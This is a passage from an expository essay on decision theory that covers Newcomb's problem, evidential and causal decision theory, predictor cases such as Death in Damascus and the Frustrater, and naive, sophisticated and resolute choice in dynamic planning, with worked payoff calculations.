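# Rational and correct choice: sophisticated and updateless decision procedures for agents whose choices are predicted

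## What is the question, and what does a reader need to follow it?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what she believes and wants. An agent faces two boxes. A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and she keeps the contents of whatever she takes. Earlier, a predictor forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and otherwise he left it empty. He has almost always been right about such choices, and he will not touch the boxes again. The agent knows all this and wants only to get as much money as she can.

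The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle in 1960, according to the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in a 1969 essay. Nozick's version differs slightly from the standard one, in that both of his boxes were opaque and he gave the predictor no numerical accuracy, only a reputation that inspires "enormous confidence", as Schmidtz and Wright note in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb's Problem* set the accuracy at 99%, which simplifies the arithmetic.

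Philosophers have argued about the case for over fifty years because choosing sensibly by one's own judgment, which normally goes with getting the better result, appears not to do so here.

### Probability, utility and expected utility

An agent's probability for a claim is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident she is of it. The utility of an outcome is a number that measures how much she wants it. Decision theorists list the states the world might be in, exactly one of which obtains, and each act together with each state yields an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each one weighted by its probability:

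EU(A) = P(S₁) × U(A & S₁) + … + P(Sₙ) × U(A & Sₙ)

Here A is the act, S₁ to Sₙ are the states, P is probability and U is utility. On the standard view, a rational agent picks an act with the highest expected utility.

The formula gives good advice only if the states are well chosen. The textbook chapter gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam, which she will either pass or fail. Passing is worth 1 to her if she has studied and 5 if she has done something more fun instead; failing is worth −8 if she has studied and −2 if she has not. Not studying dominates studying, which means that it has the better outcome in every state, so she concludes that she should not study. Her mistake is to ignore that her chance of passing depends on whether she studies. Suppose she gives herself a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. The expected utility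 of studying is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

Everyone agrees about the student. The disagreement is over which kind of dependence she should have taken into account, because studying is evidence that she will pass and also helps to cause her to pass. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. Its formula weights each outcome by the probability of the state given the act:

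EDT value of A = P(S₁ | A) × U(A & S₁) + … + P(Sₙ | A) × U(A & Sₙ)

The expression P(S | A) stands for P(S & A) divided by P(A). It is the confidence the agent would have in S if she learned that she was going to do A.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act expected to cause the best outcome. It comes in several versions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets side by side. In David Lewis's version of 1981, the states are full hypotheses, K₁ to Kₙ, about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. She has no influence over which of these hypotheses is true, so each one keeps the same probability whatever act she is considering:

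CDT value of A = P(K₁) × U(A & K₁) + … + P(Kₙ) × U(A & Kₙ)

An earlier version, from Robert Stalnaker and then Allan Gibbard and William Harper, uses the probability of the conditional "if the agent were to do A, S would obtain." The two versions give the same answer to Newcomb's problem.

### The sums in Newcomb's problem

The payoffs fit in a small table.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
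|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility equal dollars, and let the predictor be 99% accurate for both one-boxers and two-boxers. An agent who follows EDT treats her choice as evidence about whether the opaque box is full. She considers it 99% likely to be full if she takes only that box and 1% likely if she takes both.

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

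Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box, and she would do the same with any predictor more than 50.05% accurate, because the two sums are equal at that accuracy.

The accuracy that matters for EDT is the share of one-boxers whose choice the predictor foresaw. Schmidtz and Wright, following the philosopher Isaac Levi, warn that this can differ greatly from the share of the predictor's one-box forecasts that came true. Suppose he forecasts two boxes for 10,000 people and one box for 100, and is right about 99% of each group. Then 199 people take one box, but only 99 of them find the million.

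An agent who follows CDT starts from the fact that the opaque box is already full or empty and that her choice does not affect which. Let p be her probability that the box is full.

One box: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever p is, even if she can tell that she is about to take both and is therefore almost certain that the box is empty.

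### The case for each choice

The dominance argument for taking both boxes doesn't use probabilities. Whether the opaque box is full or empty, taking both brings in $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box. Nozick noticed that a friend who had seen inside the opaque box and wanted the agent to do well would advise taking both, whatever she saw. The agent knows what the advice would be without hearing it, and it is hard to see why the agent should act against it.

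The argument for taking one box begins with the average payoffs. If the predictor is 99% accurate, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. The agent wants only money, she knows these averages, and nothing prevents her from taking one box. Reasoning that favors two-boxing nearly always leaves those who follow it with $1,000, so it looks like a poor way to pursue money.

A one-boxer can also object that the dominance argument repeats the student's mistake. Schmidtz and Wright redraw the table with the columns "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is mistaken". One-boxing yields $1,000,000 in the first column and nothing in the second, while two-boxing yields $1,000 and $1,001,000. Neither act dominates, and since the first column has a probability of 99% whichever act the agent chooses, one-boxing has a much higher expected payoff.

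Both tables describe the same boxes and the same predictor, so we need a way to choose between them. Everyone accepts that the states in such a table should be independent of the acts. If that means that the act gives no evidence about the state, then "correct" and "mistaken" are suitable columns, and "full" and "empty" are not. If it means that the act has no causal influence on the state, then "full" and "empty" are the suitable columns, because the agent cannot change what is in the box but can make a correct forecast mistaken by choosing differently. The textbook chapter traces the difference between EDT and CDT to these two meanings of independence, and I think this is right, since neither side has made an arithmetic error.

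Both sides also face difficult cases that involve no predictor. In one of Nozick's, Joe knows that his father is either Stu, who died of a heritable disease, or Tom, who did not. The genes behind Stu's disease also incline people toward academic work. Joe would rather be an academic than an athlete, but reasons that choosing an athletic career would be evidence that he is not Stu's son. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis, since nothing Joe does can change who his father was. Defenders of EDT reply to medical examples of this type that Joe's wish to be an academic is already evidence about his genes, and once he has taken it into account, acting on the wish provides no further evidence. If the reply works, an agent who follows EDT can become an academic too, and the example no longer counts against the theory.

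The same conflict arises in the prisoner's dilemma, a more everyday case. Two suspects in separate cells must each confess or stay silent. If both confess, each serves five years; if both stay silent, each serves one; if only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves eight. Suppose one suspect thinks it 80% likely that the other, who reasons much as she does, will make the same choice. Her expected sentence is then 2.4 years if she stays silent and 4 years if she confesses, so by EDT she should stay silent. By CDT she should confess, because confessing dominates staying silent.

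The answer depends on the stipulation that the choice has no influence on the boxes. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew this for certain, and only one if they could not rule influence out. Given the payoffs, causal decision theory also favours taking one box if the agent assigns a probability above one in a thousand to the hypothesis that her choice itself settles whether the opaque box is full. Perfect accuracy in the predictor makes no difference to a causal decision theorist. Some philosophers hold that with an infallible predictor the choice is simply between a million and a thousand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard Sobel replies that the one-boxer who gets her million would still have done better by taking both.

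Philosophers remain split on whether to take one box or two. In PhilPapers' 2020 *Survey Results*, 39.0% of the 1,071 people who answered the question accepted or leaned toward two boxes, and 31.2% accepted or leaned toward one. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. About three in four decision theorists favoured two boxes, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a web forum's compilation of the same data, but that group had only 48 people.

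### Decision trees and plans

In Newcomb's problem the agent chooses once. When she chooses several times, decision theorists draw a tree, which starts from a single point and branches as time passes. At a choice point the agent picks the branch. At other points chance picks it, or another person does, such as a predictor. Each branch ends in an outcome. A student on the eve of an exam might face the following tree, with the outcomes valued as she values them at seven o'clock:

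```
7 pm --+-- stay at home: 5
       |
       +-- go to the party -- 10 pm --+-- leave: 8
                                      |
                                      +-- stay late: 2
```

The tree has two choice points, one at seven and one at ten. A plan is a rule that fixes one act for every situation the agent might face, so a plan for this evening has two parts, such as "go, and leave at ten". At seven, that is the best plan. But the student may know that by ten she will want to stay, in which case she will not carry it out. She would then lack dynamic consistency, which is agreement between the plan an agent would choose in advance and the acts she chooses when the time comes.

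Agents can deal with such a gap in different ways. A naive chooser starts on the plan that now looks best without asking whether she will follow it. A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and picks the present act that is best given them. A resolute chooser carries out the best plan because she adopted it. An updateless chooser responds to her present evidence as prescribed by the plan that looked best before she had that evidence.

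The number of plans an agent has depends on which choice points she can tell apart. In a decision tree for Newcomb's problem, the predictor moves first, and the agent then stands at one of two choice points, one where the opaque box is full and one where it is empty. She can't see which, so she faces a single situation and has two plans, to take one box or to take both. If that box were transparent, she would face two situations and have four plans, including the odd-looking plan of leaving the $1,000 in the other box whatever she sees.

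### Rational choice and correct choice

A decision procedure is a rule that takes an agent's situation and returns an act. A choice is rational if the agent's own beliefs and desires best support it when she chooses, and correct if it is best by an external standard. The question is whether one procedure can pick acts that are both rational and correct.

The answer depends partly on the standard of correctness. By the standard of actual payoff, the correct act is the option that yields the most as things stand. In Newcomb's problem that is two-boxing, whether the opaque box is full or empty. The standard of average payoff instead favors the act that comes from the procedure whose users do best on average. With a 99% accurate predictor, that act is one-boxing, and one-boxers average $979,000 more than two-boxers.

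## How can a rational choice differ from the correct one?

Jill is a doctor whose patient has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. She can prescribe one of three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. The philosopher Frank Jackson published this case in 1991, and Mason uses it in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (2013) to ask whether the right act depends on how things are or on what a reasonable agent would believe.

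Suppose partial relief is worth 90, a cure 100 and death 0, and that drug A is certain to give partial relief. A realistic value for death would be far below zero, which would strengthen the case for A.

| | B is the cure | C is the cure |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 90 | 90 |
| Drug B | 100 | 0 |
| Drug C | 0 | 100 |

Jill thinks B and C are equally likely to be the cure, so each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. A has an expected utility of 90, so it is the rational choice. But if B is in fact the cure, B is the correct choice by the standard of actual payoff.

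Jill knows as she writes the prescription that A is incorrect, because in each column some other drug does better. But she shouldn't pick the drug most likely to be correct. That rule would favor B or C, which each have an even chance of being correct, and it ignores how bad a mistake would be. Prescribing A falls 10 short of the best drug, while guessing wrong between B and C falls 100 short.

*Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, by Muñoz and Spencer, discusses a case in which a hundred miners are all in one of two shafts and a flood is coming. Blocking the miners' shaft saves all of them, blocking the other drowns all of them, and blocking neither drowns ten. A rescuer who thinks the shafts equally likely should block neither, although she knows this is not the best thing to do.

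Some philosophers disagree with the verdict about Jill. Fred Feldman, writing about a case with the same structure, holds that the doctor ought to prescribe whichever drug would actually be best. Mason points out that ordinary speech allows for both views. Once Jill learns which drug was the cure, she can say that B would have been the right one to prescribe, and her patient can reply that she did the right thing by playing it safe. These two judgments are compatible if we use separate words for them. Feldman and Jackson disagree about which one moral rightness depends on.

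The agent's beliefs can also differ from her evidence. *Living with Uncertainty*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes a variant used by the philosopher Michael Zimmerman in which drug A would be best, Jill believes that B would be, and the available evidence favors C. Rationality here depends on her own beliefs, so the rational choice is B, even if she formed that belief carelessly.

### Why taking both boxes is correct even when it pays $1,000

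Spencer and Wells define the actual value of an option in *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2017) as the value of the outcome that would result if the agent chose it. The correct option is the one with the highest actual value. What other people earned in other situations doesn't affect which option is correct.

Consider a woman who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and leaves with $1,000. The opaque box was empty, so she would have left with nothing if she had taken only that one. She chose correctly, because $1,000 was the most she could get. A man who takes only the opaque box and finds the million could have had $1,001,000. He is $999,000 richer than she is and chose incorrectly. (Whether his wealth shows that he has the better procedure is a separate question, which comes up later.)

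Jill knows what drug A will do but not which drug is correct. The agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't know what either option will pay, but she does know which one pays more.

A payoff table can mislead us about actual value when the act affects the state, as with the student and her exam. In a case that Spencer and Wells adapt, an extortionist will smash a moviegoer's windshield unless she pays him $10. Refusing looks $10 better whether the windshield ends up broken or intact, but if she refuses, he will break it and a new one will cost her $1,000, so paying is correct.

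The standard presupposes that there is a fact about what would have happened if the agent had chosen otherwise. Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, finds this presupposition startling when philosophers apply it to the consequences of acts in general. It is less troubling for sealed boxes, because someone can open the box the agent left behind.

### Problems in which the better option changes

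Some predictors make it hard to act on knowledge of which option is correct. In Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper introduced to decision theory in 1978, a traveller in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already written down which city he will look in, based on a forecast of the traveller's choice, and the traveller survives only if he is in the other city.

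Let survival be worth 100 and death 0, and let the forecast be 90% accurate whichever city the traveller chooses. Suppose he is 80% confident that he will flee. His probability that Death will be in Aleppo is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so by CDT fleeing is worth 26 and staying is worth 74. He should stay. But if he becomes 80% confident that he will stay, the figures change places and he should flee. The two options are equal, at 50 each, only when he is exactly undecided. (Whether deliberation can or should come to rest there is a matter for a later section.)

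Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, calls a problem stable if some option has the highest CDT value both now and on the supposition that the agent will choose it, and unstable otherwise. Newcomb's problem is stable, since taking both boxes is $1,000 better whichever choice we suppose the agent will make. Death in Damascus is unstable. On the supposition that the traveller will flee, fleeing is worth 10 and staying is worth 90. He may have good evidence about which city is correct, but he would lose that evidence by deciding to go there.

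Spencer and Wells add a safe option in a case they call the Frustrater. An agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. The boxes together contain $100. If the predictor expected her to take one box, he put all the money in the other, and if he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. The CDT values of the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more and the envelope never has the highest CDT value. Yet someone who takes a box will almost certainly find it empty. Spencer and Wells conclude that she should take the envelope. Like Jill, she would then be choosing an option she knows is incorrect, because at least one of the boxes always contains more than $40.

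A determined causal decision theorist can refuse to take the envelope. Spencer grants that some do, but he prefers to keep CDT for stable problems and change the theory for unstable ones. In an unstable problem, the agent uses less detailed hypotheses about the world, leaving out progressively more of recent history, until some option is best and remains best supposing she chooses it. In the Frustrater, she must leave out the prediction and everything after it. The resulting hypotheses don't specify where the money is, so each box is worth about nothing to someone who takes it, and the envelope is worth $40. Spencer describes this part of his theory as speculative.

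### Two arguments for taking both boxes

The dominance argument for two-boxing needs the general premise that, when an agent knows she has no influence over the state, it is never rational for her to choose an option if another has a better outcome in every state. Spencer and Wells favor two-boxing but think this premise is false.

In their first counterexample, a firefighter has calculated the expected value of entering a building by each of three doors, but she has lost the results and has no time to recalculate. She remembers that the middle door came to 9 and that the others came to 0 and 10, but not which was which. Like Jill, she should take the safe option, the middle door. Spencer and Wells then stipulate that the right-hand door is better than the others in every state, though she hasn't noticed this. They hold that she should still use the middle door. A defender of the premise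 can reply that decision theory describes agents who see everything that follows from their beliefs. Spencer and Wells disagree, but they also offer a case that doesn't depend on a lapse of memory.

In this second case, the Semi-Frustrater, an agent presses a white or a black button, with either hand, and receives the contents of the box of that color. A predictor has put $100 in one box and nothing in the other, trying to put the money in the box she won't choose. He is 90% reliable about people who use their right hand but only 50% reliable about people who use their left. Using the right hand earns a $5 bonus.

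| | $100 in white box | $100 in black box |
|---|---|---|
| White, right hand | $105 | $5 |
| White, left hand | $100 | $0 |
| Black, right hand | $5 | $105 |
| Black, left hand | $0 | $100 |

Pressing either button with her right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with her left, wherever the money is. But using her right hand earns 0.1 × $105 + 0.9 × $5 = $15 on average, while using her left earns $50. Spencer and Wells say she should press either button with her left hand.

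That looks inconsistent with two-boxing, since one-boxers also earn more by taking an option that is worse in every state. Spencer and Wells reply that one-boxers usually choose in a room containing over a million dollars and two-boxers in a room containing $1,000, whereas everyone in the Semi-Frustrater has $105 available. Right-handers therefore can't blame their poor results on having less money available. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show what is wrong with the thought that an agent who has settled on the white button might as well collect the $5.

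The verdict also has an unwelcome consequence, which Spencer accepts in his later paper. If the predictor and the rewards stay the same but the agent can choose only the white box, the right hand is better than the left in every state, and Spencer says that she must use her right hand. So pressing white with the left hand is rational when black is also available and irrational when it isn't, even though she would not have chosen black in either case.

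Having given up the premise, Spencer and Wells offer a replacement, which they call the Objective Argument. An agent has what they call stable access to actual value if she can know of some option that it has the highest actual value, and could still know this on the supposition that she will choose it. The traveller in Death in Damascus lacks stable access, and so do Jill and the agent in the Semi-Frustrater. The argument has two premises:

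1. If an agent can stably know that one option has the highest actual value, she is rationally required to choose it.
2. In Newcomb's problem, she can stably know this about taking both boxes.

It follows that she is rationally required to take both boxes. The second premise is hard to deny, given the stipulation that her choice doesn't affect the contents.

The first premise rests on the idea that we use expected utility as a guide because we often can't tell which option is correct. When we can tell, and choosing the option wouldn't undermine our knowledge, we don't need expected utility, on this view. Muñoz and Spencer show that the idea needs careful wording. The rescuer at the mine knows that the best act is one that blocks a shaft, yet she shouldn't block a shaft, because she doesn't know which one to block. The Objective Argument avoids this difficulty if its first premise applies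 only to fully specified options, such as taking both boxes.

A one-boxer can object that actual value is the wrong standard. Arif Ahmed, a committed one-boxer, suggested to Spencer and Wells an alternative that they call e-actual value. An option's e-actual value is the value the agent would expect from it if she knew every fact that her choice gives no evidence about. Her choice is evidence about the opaque box, so those facts exclude its contents, and one-boxing comes out far ahead, as it does under EDT. Spencer and Wells respond with the Frustrater. If box A in fact contains the $100, the best choice is surely box A, but the envelope has the highest e-actual value.

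This is a serious objection to e-actual value as an account of what is in fact best. It is less clearly a reason for a one-boxer to change her mind, since she could concede that two-boxing is correct by actual payoff but deny that rationality must follow a known ranking. Someone who takes both boxes knows she is getting the larger of two sums, and also that both are almost certainly small. A follower of EDT thinks the second fact matters more, but the first premise assumes it doesn't.

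### Can it be irrational to choose what you know is best?

According to Gallow's *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, Spencer has also defended a principle that he calls Knowingly and considers undeniable. Under this principle, if you know that you will choose an option, and know that it is better than every other available option, then it is permissible to choose it.

Spencer argues against a rule he named MaxRat, which David Barnett, Abelard Podgorski and Gallow have defended. An option is ratifiable if it still looks best by CDT on the supposition that you choose it, and MaxRat treats ratifiability as a matter of degree. With two options, you suppose that you choose the first and work out how much better than the second you would then expect it to be. You do the same for the second, then pick the option with the larger margin. Because the rule relies on suppositions, the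 option it selects doesn't depend on how confident you are about what you will do.

Amelia must choose between envelopes *a* and *b*. If her fairy godfather predicted *a*, he put $1 in *a* and left *b* empty. If he predicted *b*, he put $2 in *b* and left *a* empty. She is certain that he predicted correctly. The margin is $1 for *a* and $2 for *b*, so by MaxRat she must take *b*. By CDT, what she should do depends on what she expects to do. If her probability of taking *a* is p, then *a* is worth p dollars and *b* is worth 2 × (1 − p) dollars, so she should take *a* when p is above two thirds.

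Now suppose that Amelia has firmly resolved to take *a*, always carries out her resolutions, and so knows that she will take it. She can deduce that *a* contains $1 and *b* nothing. She may take *a* under Spencer's principle but not under MaxRat. Gallow accepts that the two conflict, but he uses another pair of envelopes to show that CDT also conflicts with Spencer's principle.

Casey must choose between *c* and *d*. If his fairy godmother predicted *c*, she put $1 in *c* and nothing in *d*. If she predicted *d*, she put $1,000,000 in *d* and nothing in *c*. Casey is certain that she predicted correctly. Suppose his probability of taking *d* is one in a million. His CDT values are then as follows.

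Envelope *c*: 0.999999 × $1 + 0.000001 × $0 = $0.999999

Envelope *d*: 0.999999 × $0 + 0.000001 × $1,000,000 = $1

CDT requires Casey to take *d*. Spencer's rule for two options does too, because *d* looks better now and would look even better if Casey supposed he would take it. But if Casey can know that he will take *c* without being absolutely certain of it, and he does take it, then he knows that *c* contains $1 and *d* contains nothing. Knowingly therefore permits *c*, which both CDT and Spencer's rule forbid.

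The reply depends on whether Casey has this knowledge. We could deny that anyone knows what she will choose while she is still deliberating, but then Amelia doesn't know either, and the objection to MaxRat fails. We could instead say that knowledge requires certainty, which protects CDT because a Casey certain of taking *c* would value *d* at zero. But an Amelia certain of taking *a* might have no well-defined probabilities on the supposition that she takes *b*, and MaxRat might then give her no advice that could conflict with the principle.

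Spencer has one defense that treats the two cases differently, which is that you can't know that one thing is better than another if the first has a lower expected value. Amelia passes this test when she is confident of taking *a*, and Casey fails it by a millionth of a dollar. Gallow answers with an analogy to height. Grant is six feet tall. Emilia is almost certainly five feet tall, but has a one-in-a-million chance of having been made two million feet tall by a growth ray, so her expected height is about seven feet. If the ray did not in fact enlarge her, it seems we can know that Grant is taller, even though his expected height is lower.

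The example seems to count against Spencer's defense, which implies that people who sensibly insure their houses don't know that they won't need the insurance. He could accept this implication, and many people would say the same anyway. Gallow instead concludes from insurance that, if knowledge is compatible with a small chance of error, it can be irrational to act on what one knows when the stakes of being wrong are high enough.

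Gallow also argues that Spencer should not be attached to Knowingly, because Spencer rejects a close relative of it, on which you may choose any option that you know to be best, whether or not you know that you will choose it. Suppose Imogen must choose between envelopes *i* and *j*. If the prediction was that she would take *i*, then *i* is empty and *j* contains $10. If the prediction was that she would take *j*, then *i* contains $2 and *j* contains $1. She is certain that the prediction was correct. If she knows that she will take *j*, she knows that *i* is better, but Spencer's theory requires her to take *j*. Gallow finds the two principles equally attractive, but there is a reason to treat them differently. Amelia would still know that *a* is better if she took it, whereas Imogen knows that *i* is better only if she doesn't take it.

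Casey's case raises more problems, including one for the Objective Argument. He can know that *c* has the highest actual value, and would still know it on the supposition that he takes *c*, so the first premise requires him to take *c*. But Spencer and Wells also hold that an agent must maximize CDT value whenever she can stably know which option does so, which requires him to take *d*. Unless they adopt Spencer's defense, they need to replace knowledge with certainty in the first premise. This change doesn't affect their case for two-boxing, because the agent in Newcomb's problem can be certain that taking both boxes yields more than taking one.

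For single choices, rationality and correctness are still linked in a narrow range of cases. If one option has a higher payoff than every other in every state that the agent considers possible, she has no influence over the state, and she can see all this, that option is both correct and rationally required. Spencer accepts a principle of this kind, CDT entails it, and MaxRat never conflicts with it. It is weaker than the principle that Spencer and Wells reject, because it applies only when one option is better than all the others, which is not so in the Semi-Frustrater. It also doesn't apply to Jill, the traveller or Casey. It does apply in Newcomb's problem, where it requires two-boxing, so a one-boxer has to reject even this principle or judge her choice by something other than the act's payoff.

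## How do naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers treat their own later acts?

The cases in the previous section involve a single choice. When an agent will choose again later, the value of her present act can depend on her later ones, so she needs some way to factor them in. The standard account of how agents do this began in economics, with a problem about spending over time.

### Strotz on abandoning one's own plans

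Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer with a fixed stock of goods to use up over some period. The consumer picks the plan he likes best, giving less weight to enjoyment that is further away, and he can reconsider at any time. Strotz found that in general the consumer would not keep to the plan, even if nothing surprised him.

Divide the period into days for simplicity. On day s, the consumer values the rest of his plan as follows:

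V(s) = λ(0) × u(s) + λ(1) × u(s + 1) + λ(2) × u(s + 2) + …

Here u(s) is the consumer's enjoyment on day s, and λ(n) is the weight he gives to a day that is n days away. Suppose the weights are 1 for today, 0.5 for tomorrow and 0.4 for the day after. He can have a treat worth 10 on Tuesday or one worth 15 on Wednesday. On Monday, these are worth 5 and 6 to him, so he plans to wait. On Tuesday, they are worth 10 and 7.5, and he no longer wants to wait. Strotz showed that we can rule out such reversals only if the weight falls by the same proportion with each day of delay, so that λ(n) = kⁿ for some constant k. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, he would prefer Tuesday's treat on both days.

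A consumer who doesn't notice the conflict keeps making plans and abandoning them. Strotz called him a spendthrift, and later writers call him naive. A consumer who does notice has two strategies. He can precommit, by binding himself in advance or arranging a penalty for abandoning his plan. Strotz himself took his salary in twelve monthly payments, although he could have taken it in nine and earned interest. Or he can follow what Strotz called consistent planning, and choose the best plan that he will actually carry out. Precommitment gives better results when nothing is uncertain, but people who are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities also have reason to keep their options open.

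Strotz also considered keeping to a plan merely because it was once the best one. He thought this would be irrational if the plan was no longer best.

### The potential addict

In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond took the problem beyond consumption with an example that Lotito works through in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. A man is considering whether to try an addictive drug. Suppose that, before trying it, he values trying it and then stopping at 10, abstaining at 5 and becoming an addict at 0. But he knows that once he has tried the drug he will prefer to continue.

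```
before trying --+-- abstain: 5
                |
                +-- try -- after trying --+-- stop: 10

|

+-- continue: 0
```

A naive, or myopic, agent tries the drug to get 10, then prefers to continue, and ends with 0. Hammond calls an agent who follows Strotz's consistent planning "sophisticated". This agent predicts that he would continue if he tried the drug, so he compares 0 with 5 and abstains.

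The philosopher Edward McClennen added the resolute agent in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. This agent adopts the plan he judges best at the first choice point and follows it at later ones, even if he would then prefer something else. He tries the drug, stops as planned, and gets 10.

The naive agent thinks he can decide now whether he will stop later, just as he decides whether to try the drug. The sophisticated agent predicts whether he will stop, as he would predict another person's behavior. The resolute agent regards his stopping as fixed by his plan, and follows the plan when the time comes.

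At the first choice point, the naive agent and the resolute agent both try the drug and may even give the same reasons, so they differ only at the second. A sophisticated agent who knew he was resolute would also try the drug, since he would forecast that he would stop. Sophistication and resolution both allow looking ahead, but they conflict over what to do at the second choice point, where a sophisticated agent does whatever he then prefers.

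The naive agent's choice is irrational in this example because he knows how his preferences will change but doesn't use that knowledge. Someone who didn't know the drug was addictive could rationally try it, but the choice would still be incorrect by the standard of actual payoff, because abstaining would have given him 5.

These comparisons measure payoffs by what the man wants before he tries the drug. After trying it, he ranks the naive agent's outcome above the resolute agent's. Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the income from an estate until he dies, and then the next eldest does. Each has his own favorites, and it isn't obvious why the first brother's wishes should determine how well the family has done. We therefore need to specify whose desires the standard of correctness uses and, for a single person, from what time.

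### Backward induction

A sophisticated agent finds her best plan by backward induction:

1. Find a choice point with no other choice points after it, and work out which branch she will prefer when she gets there.
2. Replace that choice point with the outcome of the branch she will prefer.
3. Move back one step and repeat until only the present choice is left.

A sophisticated chooser replaces each point where chance picks the branch with its expected utility. At each choice point, she uses the preferences she will have there to predict what she will choose, and replaces the point with that choice. The potential addict only has to replace the second choice point with "continue".

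Lotito's *Resolute Choice in interaction* describes a longer tree in which two players take turns. The same tree can represent one person whose tastes change and then change back. Suppose a woman has her morning tastes at the first and third choice points and her evening tastes at the second. At each point she can stop or go on. The numbers below show only the order of her preferences among the outcomes, with 3 as the best.

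| Outcome | How she gets it | Morning tastes | Evening tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* | Stop at the first point | 1 | 2 |
| *c* | Stop at the second point | 0 | 1 |
| *b* | Stop at the third point | 3 | 0 |
| *a* | Never stop | 2 | 3 |

At the third point she will prefer *b* to *a*, so she will stop. Her choice at the second point is therefore between *c* and *b*, and she will stop there too, given her evening tastes. Her choice at the first point is then between *d* and *c*, so she stops at once and gets *d*. Yet she prefers *a* to *d* by both her morning and her evening tastes. A resolute agent gets *a* by continuing at every point.

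Sophisticated choice can even do worse than naive choice. Suppose that her evening ranking, from best to worst, is *a*, *c*, *b*, *d*. Backward induction still leads to *d*. A naive agent goes on at the first choice point hoping for *b*, goes on at the second hoping for *a*, then stops at the third and gets *b*, which is better than *d* by both sets of tastes. Lotito credits a 1982 paper by Grout with the general result that preferences can have this effect in any tree with at least three choice points.

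The second ranking also creates a difficulty for the resolute agent. Morning and evening, she prefers both *a* and *b* to *d*, but in the morning she prefers *b* to *a* and in the evening *a* to *b*. She therefore can't choose between them just by aiming to improve on *d*. Lotito suggests that her morning and evening selves would have to strike a bargain.

### Which acts can she choose now?

Whether an agent can simply choose the best plan depends on what counts as one of her options. Hedden (2012) argues in *Consistency in Choice and Credence* that her options are only the decisions she can make now.

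Hedden asks what an agent ought to do given her own beliefs, and he thinks she should normally be in a position to know the answer. He therefore sets three conditions on options. She must be able to take the option, she must believe that she can, and her options can't differ unless her beliefs or desires differ. Ordinary acts don't meet these conditions. A driver whose brakes have failed without warning can decide to stop the car but can't stop it, even though her beliefs and desires may be exactly those of a driver whose brakes work.

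On this view, trying the drug and then stopping is not one of the potential addict's options, because it is a sequence of acts at different times. Deciding to try it and then stop is an option, but its value depends on whether he would carry out the decision. If he would do so with probability q, and would otherwise become an addict, the expected utility of deciding this is 10q, which is higher than the 5 he gets from abstaining only if q is above one half. Hammond's potential addict knows he would keep taking the drug, so q is 0 and he should abstain.

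This is the advice a sophisticated agent follows, extended to uncertain forecasts. Under it, the rational choice can differ from the correct one. An addict who sets q at 0.4 should abstain, but if he would in fact have stopped, trying the drug would have been the correct choice, judged by actual payoff.

An agent's preferences can lead to a series of acts that leaves the agent worse off by their own standards. Hedden also denies that this proves the preferences irrational, though many philosophers think it does. He argues that an agent cannot choose the whole series at any one time, and that only the decisions within it can be rational or irrational. The woman who gets *d* when she could have had *a* may therefore have made no irrational decision.

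In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) is not fully satisfied with treating options as identical to decisions, but he proposes that something is an option only if the agent could now make a decision that would bring it about. By this test, trying the drug and then stopping may be an option for one person but not for another, depending on whether a decision made beforehand would still control what they did after trying it.

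### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have a parallel dispute about an example that Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published in 1986. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has time to do it, so the best course would be to accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, which would be worse than declining and letting someone less qualified review the book.

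Actualists such as Jackson and Pargetter say he ought to decline. They judge each act by what would actually happen if he performed it, and if he accepted, there would be no review. Possibilists say he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action he could take.

To see the case for actualism, suppose the professor's assistant answers the invitation for him. If the assistant knows the professor would never write the review, the assistant should decline. The professor knows the same facts, and his acceptance would have the same result, so it is hard to see why he should answer differently.

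A possibilist can reply that the professor, unlike the assistant, controls whether he writes the review. Only his own unwillingness would stop him. If he ought to decline, he seems to escape a duty just because he wouldn't carry it out.

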